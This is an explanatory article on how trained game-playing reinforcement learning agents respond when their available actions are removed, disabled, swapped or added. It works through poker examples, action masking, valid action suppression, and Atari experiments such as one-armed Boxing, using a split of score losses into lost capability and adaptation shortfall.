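# How trained game-playing agents respond when their available actions change

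## Actions, policies and the ways an action set can change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks one of the actions available to it, and receives a numerical reward, such as the chips it wins in a hand of poker or a point for reaching the exit of a maze. Over many thousands of games it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Such agents play Go, chess and poker better than any human, but most learn with a fixed list of actions, and that list can change, for example when a robot's motor burns out or a regulator bans a trading strategy. The agent then has to act on what it learned with the old list, and how badly it does depends partly on which actions it has lost and partly on how well it uses the rest.

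### Policies and Q-values

Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The rule is usually a neural network or a table. Part of a poker policy, for example, might be "always call a bet when holding the highest card". Many agents derive their policy from Q-values, which are their estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. If a maze's exit is immediately to the agent's right, the agent might give "step right" a Q-value of 1 and "step left" 0.8, because stepping left only delays the exit.

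Q-learning, one of the basic methods, corrects these estimates after every step. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, gives the standard update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward that followed and s′ the next situation. The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next situation, so a change in the action set can also affect the value estimates for earlier actions. If the best action at the end of a corridor disappears, the agent's estimates for every step leading into that corridor are too high until it relearns them.

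A deep Q-network (DQN) produces the estimates with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, keeping each new policy close to the last.

### Two small poker games

Against an opponent, the reward for an action depends on what the other player does, so some ideas from game theory apply. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised to be small enough to solve completely, is a simple example. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player one checks or bets one chip. If player one bets, player two either folds and loses the ante or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins the pot. If player one checks, player two can check or bet. If player two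 also checks, the higher card wins the pot. If player two bets, player one must fold or call.

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) introduced Leduc poker in *Bayes' Bluff* as a small stand-in for Texas hold'em. The deck has six cards, two each of Jack, Queen and King. Each player gets one private card, and there is a second round of betting after the dealer turns up a shared card. Players can fold, call or raise. Under the rules in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), a private card that matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

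Suppose player one in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, checks, and faces a bet. Player one cannot tell whether player two has the Jack or the King. An information set contains all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart, and Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. If player two bets only with the King, for example, player one's best response with the Queen is to fold to every bet.

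A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, player two always bets the King after a check and bluffs with the Jack one time in three. If player one checks the Queen and player two bets, player two therefore has the Jack a quarter of the time. Calling wins two chips in those cases and loses two in the rest, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so player one does equally well either way.

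The value of a game is what a player earns on average when both sides play optimally. For player one in Kuhn poker, it is −1/18 of a chip per hand. For player one in Leduc poker, Kujur (2026) calculates a value of about −0.087 in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Exploitability is how far below the game's value a best-responding opponent can push a strategy's average earnings. In Kuhn poker, a player one who always checks and then folds to any bet loses the one-chip ante on every hand to an opponent who always bets, so that strategy's exploitability is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94 chips per hand.

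Agents often learn such games by self-play, against themselves or another learner that improves alongside them. If a Kuhn poker agent starts to bluff too often, its opponent will learn to call after some thousands of hands.

### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is to remove an action before the agent chooses. In Kuhn poker, for example, player one might no longer be allowed to bet. Programmers remove actions with a filter called an action mask, which game programs routinely use to stop agents from attempting illegal moves. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, distinguishes this from interfering with an action after the agent has picked it, because removing actions can leave the agent with only one, and therefore no decision to make.

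In a second kind of change, the agent can still choose the action, but choosing it has no effect. For example, an agent in a maze selects "up" and stays where it is. The agent still rates the action as highly as before, so it can waste many turns on it. This cannot happen when the action is barred from selection.

Sometimes the environment carries out a different action from the one the agent picked. For example, the agent selects "left" but moves up. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, represents this with a function that takes the agent's action and passes an altered version to the environment.

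An action set can also grow, as when a character in a fighting game gains a new kick. The old policy has either no Q-value for the new action or an arbitrary one. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) treats such growth as a drift in the environment that standard Q-learning handles poorly.

Finally, the action labels can change places. For example, the policy's first output used to move the agent left and now moves it right, while the second now moves it left instead of right. The game and the available moves stay the same, and only the mapping from the policy's outputs to those moves changes.

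Existing classifications each cover only some of the ways an action set can change. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, compare the old set with the new one and distinguish expansion, contraction, partial change (some actions are removed and others added) and complete change (no old action remains). They assume that an action present in both sets does the same thing in both, which leaves out dead, replaced and relabelled actions. Balloch instead holds the number of actions fixed and changes what an action requires or does. In one of the resulting grid worlds, picking up an object takes two commands after the change instead of one. In another, a forward step moves the agent two squares instead of one, which may well help it. Balloch therefore also sorts changes by whether they make the best solution longer, shorter or neither.

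### Timing, warning and cause

If the available actions change during training, the agent is still updating its policy and may learn to work around the change. After training, developers often freeze the policy, so the agent can adapt only in ways the policy already allows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys some newer agents whose parameters stay fixed after deployment but whose behaviour can still change because their input includes a record of recent play. This record can mislead an agent, since an action that worked fifty moves ago may now do something else.

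What the agent knows also matters. In Balloch's grid worlds, the agent isn't told about the change and discovers it only by encountering it. The victim agents in Kujur's study of attackers have slightly more information. They know nothing about the attacker, but the program offers them only the permitted actions, so they never attempt a barred one. An agent in that position can still make a mistake earlier in the game, by steering towards a situation in order to use an action that will be unavailable when it gets there.

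Kujur lists hardware failures, new regulations and withdrawn software interfaces as causes of changes to the available actions, and Pan and colleagues add software updates and physical damage. These events happen regardless of which actions the agent most needs, whereas an attacker will remove actions at the decisions where their loss does the most harm. Opponents also restrict one another (a check in chess rules out most replies), but these restrictions are part of the game, and the agent has trained with them throughout.

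### Action sets among other distribution shifts

A changed action set is one case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the conditions in which an agent learned and those it meets later. The most detailed recent map of such shifts comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step of play as a product:

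p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change on its own. In order, the factors are the starting state, the agent's observation o of a state, the implementation of the policy (the numerical precision and hardware that turn it into an action), the transition dynamics (how the state changes after an action), and the reward. The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen, which can be between training and deployment, during continuing play, or both.

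The separation matters in practice because agents that cope with one change can fail at another. Wibowo and colleagues trained agents in a 30-by-30 grid and changed one factor after 250 of 400 episodes, while the agents kept learning. When stationary obstacles began to move, DQN agents were reaching the goal in 91% of episodes by the end and PPO agents in 40%. When the agent's view was instead shifted by one cell, the figures were 61% for DQN and 90% for PPO. These are averages over only five runs, and results varied considerably between runs, but gaps this large suggest that robustness is not a single quality.

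The taxonomy has no component for the action set, though some of the five kinds of change fit under other headings. Wibowo and colleagues classify noise added to an action after the agent has chosen it as a change in transition dynamics, because a stands for the action as chosen. By the same reasoning, dead, replaced and relabelled actions belong there too, since the same choice now leads to a different next state. A mask fits less well. It alters the probabilities p(a | s, o), so it is closest to policy implementation, but the examples under that heading are rounding, pruning and hardware execution, which are features of the agent's machinery rather than rules of the game. None of the five headings covers added actions, which enlarge the range of a itself.

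Run and Ding's survey has a category called "action semantics", which covers both the list of available actions and the map from actions to effects. They list masking and reordering as ways to test an agent. The survey covers only agents that adapt through a record of recent play while their parameters stay fixed.

### Dividing a fall in score

Suppose an agent averages 100 points a game, someone removes one of its actions, and its average drops to 40. The fall of 60 points is no evidence of a bad policy by itself, because it may be that nobody could score more than 40 without that action. What settles the matter is a third score, from an agent trained for the changed game and playing the same opponent. Say that agent averages 80. Then:

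- lost capability = old agent in the old game − agent trained for the changed game = 100 − 80 = 20
- adaptation shortfall = agent trained for the changed game − old agent in the changed game = 80 − 40 = 40

Lost capability is the part of the fall that even a player trained for the changed game would suffer. The adaptation shortfall is the rest, and it is the only part that counts as evidence of a brittle policy. The two always add up to the whole fall. With other invented numbers the split can look very different:

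| Change | Old agent, old game | Old agent, changed game | Agent trained for changed game | Lost capability | Adaptation shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful action barred | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Indispensable action barred | 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Labels reordered | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Useful action added | 100 | 100 | 130 | −30 | 30 |

Reordering the actions doesn't change the game, so any drop in performance it causes is entirely shortfall. Adding an action can produce a gain in capability, which counts as negative lost capability. When it does, an agent trained before the change falls short of what the new game allows even if it plays exactly as well as before.

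The adaptation shortfall is related to dynamic regret, which Run and Ding recommend for changing environments. Dynamic regret adds up over time the gap between an agent and the best policy for the current environment, and the adaptation shortfall is this gap for a single change. Measures built only from scores before and after a change cannot isolate the shortfall. Wibowo and colleagues, for instance, count an agent as recovered when it reaches a target such as 90% of the performance scale. If the best possible score after the change is 80%, a perfect player would count as unrecovered.

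The opponent has to stay fixed throughout, as Kuhn poker shows. If player one may not put in any chip beyond the ante, it can only check and then fold to a bet. Against an opponent who keeps to the equilibrium strategy, this restriction lowers player one's average result by about 0.17 chips per hand, from −1/18 to −2/9. An opponent that can learn will start betting every hand and win them all, which lowers player one's result to −1. Player one makes the same moves in both cases, and training could not have changed them, so the adaptation shortfall is zero. The further loss of 0.78 chips comes entirely from the change in the opponent. Kujur measured similar results with learning agents, which averaged −0.228 per hand against a fixed equilibrium opponent and −0.926 in self-play.

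The choice of opponent affects the comparison even when the opponent is fixed. As Southey and colleagues point out, equilibrium play assumes a perfect adversary, and a player who learns a weak adversary's habits can win more than the value of the game. If the old agent learned by self-play and the comparison agent trained against one weak opponent, some of the gap between them existed before any action was removed. A fair comparison gives both agents the same training opponent and similar amounts of training, because a half-trained comparison agent scores too low, and the effect of too little training then looks like lost capability.

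## What a trained policy does when its preferred action is unavailable

When a mask blocks an agent's preferred action, the agent immediately picks another without reconsidering its plan. It computes this choice from scores it learned while the preferred action was available, and those scores can be a poor guide to the remaining actions.

### From network outputs to a choice

A policy network outputs one number for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing by the total. To apply a mask, the program leaves the barred actions out of this calculation. If A is the set of available actions in situation s and y(a) is the logit of action a, the probability of choosing an available action is

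π(a | s, A) = exp(y(a)) / Σ exp(y(a′)), summed over the actions a′ in A

and the probability of a barred action is zero. In practice, as Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain, programmers usually replace each barred logit with a huge negative number such as −100,000,000, whose exponential is practically zero.

Suppose three actions have logits of 3, 1 and 0.9:

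| Action | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability, all available | Probability, first barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 20.09 | 80% | 0% |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 11% | 52% |
| Third | 0.9 | 2.46 | 10% | 48% |

When its preferred action is masked, the agent chooses almost evenly between two actions that it used to take about one time in ten each. Masking leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at about 1.1 to 1. That ratio previously had little effect on the agent's results, but it now determines how the agent chooses every move.

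The effect can be much worse when the policy gave its preferred action nearly all the probability. For example, a Leduc poker agent might hold a King, with a King as the shared card, and face a bet. It raises 98% of the time, calls 1.2% and folds 0.8%. Folding the best hand in the game is a blunder, but at 0.8% it loses very little on average. If a mask removes the raise and the other two probabilities are rescaled, the agent folds that hand 40% of the time.

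Agents that use Q-values follow a simpler rule, which is to take the available action with the highest value. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes the usual way to do this in a DQN, which is to set the Q-value of every barred action to negative infinity. If the numbers in the table were Q-values, the agent would take the second action every time. That is better than choosing randomly between the second and third if the second really is better, but if the gap of 0.1 is an estimation error, the agent makes the same mistake on every visit.

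A Q-value is meaningful on its own, but a logit matters only relative to the other logits (adding 5 to all of them does not change the action probabilities). Training adjusts logits to make good actions more frequent, and the second-highest logit does not necessarily belong to the second-best action.

### When the next-ranked action is the right choice

Even with perfectly accurate Q-values, the next action in the ranking is only sometimes the best one left, depending largely on how long the removal lasts. Suppose the character in a platform game can jump onto a ledge, walk left or walk right, and the path to the right leads to a gap it can cross only by jumping. If jumping is unavailable for a single turn, the old ranking of left and right still holds, because the character will be able to jump again when it reaches the gap. But the path to the right becomes a dead end if jumping is permanently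 unavailable, and its Q-value is then far too high.

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies a case between these two, in which the available actions change at random. Each time the agent reaches a state, the environment draws a new set of available actions, and the agent sees the set before it chooses. The probability of drawing each set can depend on the current state but not on anything that happened earlier. One of the paper's examples is online advertising, where adverts become unavailable as campaigns end or run short of budget.

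They proved that in this setting there is always an optimal policy that consists of one ranked list of actions per state. The agent takes the first available action on the list. This works because once the agent has taken an action, the reward, the next state and the later draws are the same whatever the alternatives were, so one action can't be better than another in one set and worse in a different set. Without this result, a policy might need a separate decision for every possible set, and ten actions can form 1,023 sets. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits*, had already used the best ordering of actions as a benchmark for one-step choices, where an action doesn't affect the situations that follow.

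However, the ranking has to come from Q-values that account for missing actions. Boutilier and colleagues show why with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can always Stay or Go. Both earn 0.5, but Go leads to the second state. There, Down is always available and earns nothing, while Up earns 1 but is available only with probability p. Both lead back to the first state.

An agent that learned with Up always available alternates between Go and Up and earns (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 per step. Now suppose Up is available on only one visit in five. The old policy still goes to the second state every time, takes Up when it can and Down when it can't, and averages (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35. An agent that never left the first state would earn 0.5. Splitting the fall in the way described earlier gives:

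| Probability that Up is available | Old policy | Best policy | Lost capability | Adaptation shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The old policy remains optimal as long as Up is available at least half the time, so its lower reward in that range does not indicate brittleness. When Up is available less often, the policy is suboptimal. Its mistake is in the first state, where every action is available. In the second state it correctly ranks Up above Down at every value of p, so observing it only when Up is missing would not reveal the mistake.

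Q-learning needs one change to learn the right values. Boutilier and colleagues restrict the maximum in its update to the actions that were available on that visit. With p at 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the modified method gives Stay a value of 5 and Go a value of 4.73, so the agent chooses Stay. For an agent that trained with Up always available, the values are 7.13 and 7.37, so it chooses Go. Boutilier and colleagues proved that the modified method converges to the optimal Q-values if a table stores them, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

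They also planned a drive across a road network in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each road was open half the time, except one bridge, which was open less often, and the driver could wait at a junction for a fixed penalty. As they made the bridge less reliable, the optimal policy spread its journeys over more alternative routes, and expected travel time rose gradually.

### How hard it is to learn with changing action sets

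Theorists measure the difficulty of learning by the growth rate of an agent's regret, which is its accumulated adaptation shortfall. *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) showed that regret grows at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning when availability depends only on the current state and the stage of the episode. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) obtained a similar result for action sets that the agent is told at the start of each episode. Its algorithm keeps one model of how actions change the state, which stays valid under any mask, and computes a new plan for each episode using only the permitted actions. In the two-state example, such an agent would stay put from the first step if it were told at the start that Up was missing.

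Learning is much harder if the agent discovers which actions are available only on reaching a state and availability can follow any pattern. For example, a door might be open only if the agent used a particular corridor earlier. Chen and Zhang report that Drago and colleagues proved a lower bound for the general case that contains a factor of 2^(n/4) for n actions, which is 32 for 20 actions and 1,024 for 40. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that availability depends only on the current state. This assumption also rules out an attacker who chooses when to remove actions based on what the agent has just done.

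### Random availability with policy gradients

*Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. At each training step, the environment draws a set of available actions, the agent chooses one through a masked softmax, and the update uses the masked probabilities. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each set is. Under standard smoothness conditions, the method converges to a policy that no small change to the parameters would improve, although a much better policy may exist.

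They moved away from Q-learning because it can break down when the same parameters determine several Q-values, as in a neural network. Their example has two states and no rewards, so every Q-value should be zero. The estimate for the action "right" is θ in the left-hand state and 2θ in the right-hand state, and θ starts at −5. After the agent moves right, "right" is the only action available, so the update pulls θ towards 2θ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, θ goes from −5 to −5.5, then to −6.05, and keeps falling for as long as the agent replays this step. If the update also counted the unavailable action "left", whose estimate is −4, θ would settle at −4, which is still wrong.

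Replaying a single step forever is artificial, so experiments are a better guide to how much this matters. Chandak and colleagues tested three tasks, with 30 runs for each setting. When finding routes through San Francisco, where every Q-value had its own parameter, Q-learning did as well as the policy gradient methods or slightly better. In a maze where the agent moved with 16 unreliable actuators, each working 80% of the time, Q-learning eventually performed as well as the other methods but varied more between runs. When the agent recommended products from a range of 100, Q-learning levelled off at a worse policy. Each method used the best of 1,000 hyperparameter settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

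Random sets of available actions add noise to training, because a low reward may result from a bad choice or from a lack of good options. Chandak and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the estimated average value of the available actions. The correction had a large weight in the recommendation task, where the available products strongly affect profit, and a weight near zero in the other two tasks.

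### Why fallback actions are poorly learned

The agents in those experiments practised with missing actions. An agent that trains with its full action set has little reason to learn which of its inferior actions is best. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give the formula behind this. On average, an update changes an action's logit in proportion to

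π(a | s) × advantage(s, a)

The advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Because it is multiplied by the action's probability, training hardly changes the agent's preference for an action it seldom takes, however good or bad that action is.

If the three actions in the first table have true values of 10, 6 and 0, an average update at probabilities of 80%, 11% and 10% widens the gap between the second and third logits by about 0.56 times the learning rate. Once the probabilities reach 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%, an average update widens it by only 0.006 times the learning rate. From then on, the agent learns almost nothing about which fallback is better. This doesn't hurt its results in the original game, because it almost never uses either one.

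Masking an action during training has a different effect, because the action's logit gets no direct correction in states where it is barred. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four actions whose logits are all 1, so that each has a probability of 25%. The agent picks the first and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient on the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the chosen action's logit and lowers the other three. If a mask bars the third action, the probabilities of the rest rise to a third and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't distort what the agent learns about permitted actions. The barred action's logit changes only when updates at other states change parameters that the network shares across states. If the rules later permit the action,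 its logit will be largely arbitrary, unless the policy uses action representations that let it infer what an unfamiliar action does.

An agent trained without masks learns to avoid invalid actions by trying them, and it can also learn to avoid those actions in states where they are valid. Zabounidis and colleagues call this problem valid action suppression. In their illustration, an agent has to walk right along a corridor to a staircase, where "descend" is the only action that reaches the goal. Early in training, the agent tries "descend" in the corridor, where it achieves nothing, so updates lower its logit and raise the logit of "right". The same parameters determine what the agent does at the staircase, so "descend" becomes unlikely there before the agent has ever reached it.

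Their theorem has two conditions:

- At every state the agent has visited, the action is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some margin.
- The network's internal features for the unvisited state overlap with those for the visited states, so that an update in one place carries over to the other.

Given these conditions and equal starting probabilities, the probability of action a at the unvisited state s* after T updates satisfies

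π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push that the T updates have passed on to s*. With 43 actions, the starting probability is 1/43, or about 0.023, and a K of 5.5 brings it below 0.0001. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decline as exponential in the number of training steps, but that doesn't follow from the formula alone. Each update adds to K in proportion to the action's probability at the visited states, so K grows more slowly as that probability falls. The proof also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas a deep network changes them as it learns.

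A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. In theory it stops an action's probability from falling below exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest possible reward, β the size of the bonus and γ the discount factor. Huang and Ontañón's experiments used a β of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99. With those values and a maximum reward of 1, the floor is e^(−10,000), which is too low to offer any protection.

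The experiments show that suppression happens in deep networks. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, and the player can descend only when standing on a ladder and after killing eight monsters on that floor. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained agents without masks, the probability of descending where it was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With masks, it was between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents eventually recovered. The largest network finished with an average return of 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them, so the lack of masks mainly slowed training.

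Invalid commands in Craftax do nothing and carry no penalty, so a wasted turn is enough to make an agent suppress an action. By the same mechanism, an agent that keeps learning while one of its actions has no effect could learn to avoid that action everywhere and keep avoiding it after it works again.

A fallback can also fail because it leads to situations that the agent rarely saw in training. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained an agent to play μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. Their best agent won 91% of its games against a pool of other programs. It struggled most against Droplet, which usually won by destroying the agent's first barracks, something other opponents rarely did. The agent then kept trying to build another barracks until it ran out of resources. Building was still a legal action, but the agent's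 usual plan no longer worked and it had no alternative. This account is based on watching matches, and nobody trained an agent against Droplet, so it is unclear how many of those games a better-prepared agent would have won.

### Taking the mask away

The opposite change is to train an agent with a mask and then remove it. Huang and Ontañón did this in μRTS with a simple harvesting task. The agent received one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to base, and a game lasted at most 200 steps. During training, the mask limited the agent to valid units to command and valid targets to attack. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could command, so most of the choices the mask ruled out were useless.

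They repeated the experiment on four map sizes and also trained agents without masks, giving them a penalty for each invalid action instead. The table shows average returns over four training runs, using the best of four penalty settings on each map:

| Map | Trained and tested with mask | Mask removed after training | Invalid unit selections per game, mask removed | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
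| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

Every move that earned the agent 40 points is still legal without the mask, so the agent has lost no capability and each drop in score is entirely adaptation shortfall. The last column shows that agents trained without a mask scored almost nothing on the larger maps. Treating those scores as the best possible without a mask would hide the shortfall, because the game would seem to have become nearly impossible and the old agent would seem to be doing remarkably well.

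Huang and Ontañón concluded that agents could still produce useful behaviour "to some extent" without the mask, and that they did much better than agents trained with penalties. That comparison holds for the three larger maps, but on the smallest, an agent trained with a mild penalty scored the full 40.

In Craftax, the largest network's return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 when Zabounidis and colleagues removed its masks, and two smaller networks also fell to −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that lost nine health points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. The μRTS agents may have kept more of their score because a wasted command in the harvesting task only delays the agent, whereas a Craftax player can starve or be attacked in the meantime.

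Training had also not required the networks to learn when an action was valid, because the mask always excluded invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 or more, in agents trained with masks, between the internal features for states where an action was valid and those for states where it wasn't.

Their remedy is a feasibility classifier, a small addition to the network that predicts from the agent's observation whether each action is valid. The classifier learns from the true masks while the agent trains with them. When the true masks are no longer available, the program bars every action to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 or less. Errors matter most for actions that the agent would otherwise take, so the training method gives more weight to predictions that would change the policy. With this weighting, the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax using predicted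 masks, compared with 21.2 under a more standard weighting.

Replacing true masks with predicted ones lowered the score of the agent with the classifier from 48.8 to 43.2, a drop of 5.6 points, or about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent that never had masks. The classifier therefore did not improve the final score over ordinary training without masks, though it did avoid the long period of suppression.

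The classifier also learns only the rules that held during training. It can recognise a ladder and predict that "descend" will work there. If the game's designers later disabled ladders without changing how they look, it would still make the same prediction.

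## Atari agents tested with altered capabilities

Researchers have compared reinforcement learning algorithms on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, for more than a decade. The agent sees the screen and picks joystick commands. Most studies train and test the agent on the same game, so they can't show how it would cope with a change. Some recent experiments instead train an agent on the ordinary game and then alter the game, in a few cases by limiting what the agent's character can do.

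### Changing a game by overwriting its memory

The games' source code isn't public, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the numbers in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars travel in line.

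Finding the right cell to overwrite can take some investigation. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

The first version of HackAtari had 50 variants of 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 200. Only a few directly affect the player's actions:

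- One-armed Boxing disables one of the boxer's arms.
- A variant of River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river, allows shooting only in front of a bridge or in a narrow corridor.
- A variant of Chopper Command, a helicopter game, forces a delay between shots.
- A variant of James Bond sends the player's shots straight up instead of diagonally.
- "Drunken" Boxing adds random movements to the player's commands.

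Most of the other variants recolour, move or remove things around the player. Such a change can make an action useless without disabling it. In Kangaroo, for instance, one variant removes the monkeys, so the player can still punch but has nothing to hit.

### Boxing with one arm

In Boxing, the agent fights a game-controlled opponent. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a boxer who reaches 100 points wins by knockout. In the one-armed variant, the agent can punch only with its right arm. (In the paper's list of modifications, the right arm is instead the disabled one.) The joystick commands stay the same, so the punch action is not masked but sometimes has no effect.

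Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 10 million frames of the ordinary game, using three random seeds, and gave other agents the same training on the one-armed variant. The agents trained on the ordinary game averaged 90.9 points in that game and 1.9 in the variant. The agents trained on the variant averaged 82.2 points in it. About 9 points of the 89-point fall are therefore lost capability, and about 80 are adaptation shortfall. The opponent follows the same program in both versions, so it can't account for any of the difference.

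The scores come from 30 episodes. The old agents' one-armed results had a standard deviation of 10.2 points, with a typical match ending between 8 points behind and 12 ahead, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 80. The estimate of lost capability is much less certain, because the one-armed specialists' results had a standard deviation of 9.3 and another three training runs could easily move their average by a few points.

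It's less clear why the old agents did so badly, because the scores don't show how they fought. They may have kept moving into positions that suited the disabled arm because they had never needed a good fallback. But disabling a punch also changes what the agent sees, since the arm no longer extends, and unfamiliar images alone can ruin an agent's play. In a later study with longer training, PPO agents fell from 99 points to −1 when their boxer was turned red and nothing else changed. Some of the 80 points may therefore reflect a failure to recognise the scene rather than poor use of the remaining arm.

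People also did worse with one arm. Delfosse and colleagues let volunteers practise the ordinary game until they felt comfortable, tested them on it for five minutes, and then switched them to the variant without any practice. Their average score fell from 0.6 to −12.8, slightly below the −10.8 of an agent that pressed buttons at random. The fall could be chance, because the study had as few as three players per game and the standard deviation was 18.8. Still, of the nine variants, this was the only one in which the average human score fell and the only one that limited the player's actions.

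### Splitting the losses in other games

HackAtari's first study is unusual in reporting scores for agents trained on the variants, which makes it possible to split the losses in the other games as well. None of the changes below Boxing in this table touches the player's actions:

| Variant | Old agent, old game | Old agent, variant | Agent trained on variant | Lost capability | Adaptation shortfall |
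|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 8.7 | 80.3 |
| Pong, opponent pauses after its shots | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −2.1 | 30.7 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | −1.3 | 8.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 84 | 1,772 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | −457 | 685 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 1,838 | 0 |
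| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 3,480 | 0 |

Adaptation shortfall accounts for nearly all of the loss in the first five rows. Large shortfalls are therefore common even when every action still works, and the one-armed Boxing result is not evidence that losing an action is especially damaging to a policy's performance.

The last two rows can't show pure lost capability, though they appear to, because removing deadly enemies and barrels makes a game easier. Human players' scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200 in Kangaroo and from 7,320 to the study's cap of 50,000 in Donkey Kong. The comparison agents failed to learn. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents in the ordinary game learn to earn points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, an agent that explores at random may never reach anything that earns a reward. When Delfosse and colleagues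 also let the agent start on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, the agent did learn to reach the joey. For these two games, the split needs other evidence of what a good player could achieve.

### River Raid with limited shooting

A year later, a much larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames, twenty times as many as in the first study. Besides DQN and PPO, the algorithms included three relatives of DQN (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) and IMPALA. C51 predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game, and here it used a more complex network.

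One-armed Boxing wasn't among the variants. Only two of the 32 directly changed what the player's actions do, by limiting fire in River Raid and by straightening the shots in James Bond:

| Player | River Raid, ordinary | River Raid, limited fire | James Bond, ordinary | James Bond, straight shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 14,030 | 757 | 972 | 22 |
| C51 | – | – | 3,056 | 94 |
| PPO | 16,186 | 933 | 2,216 | 481 |
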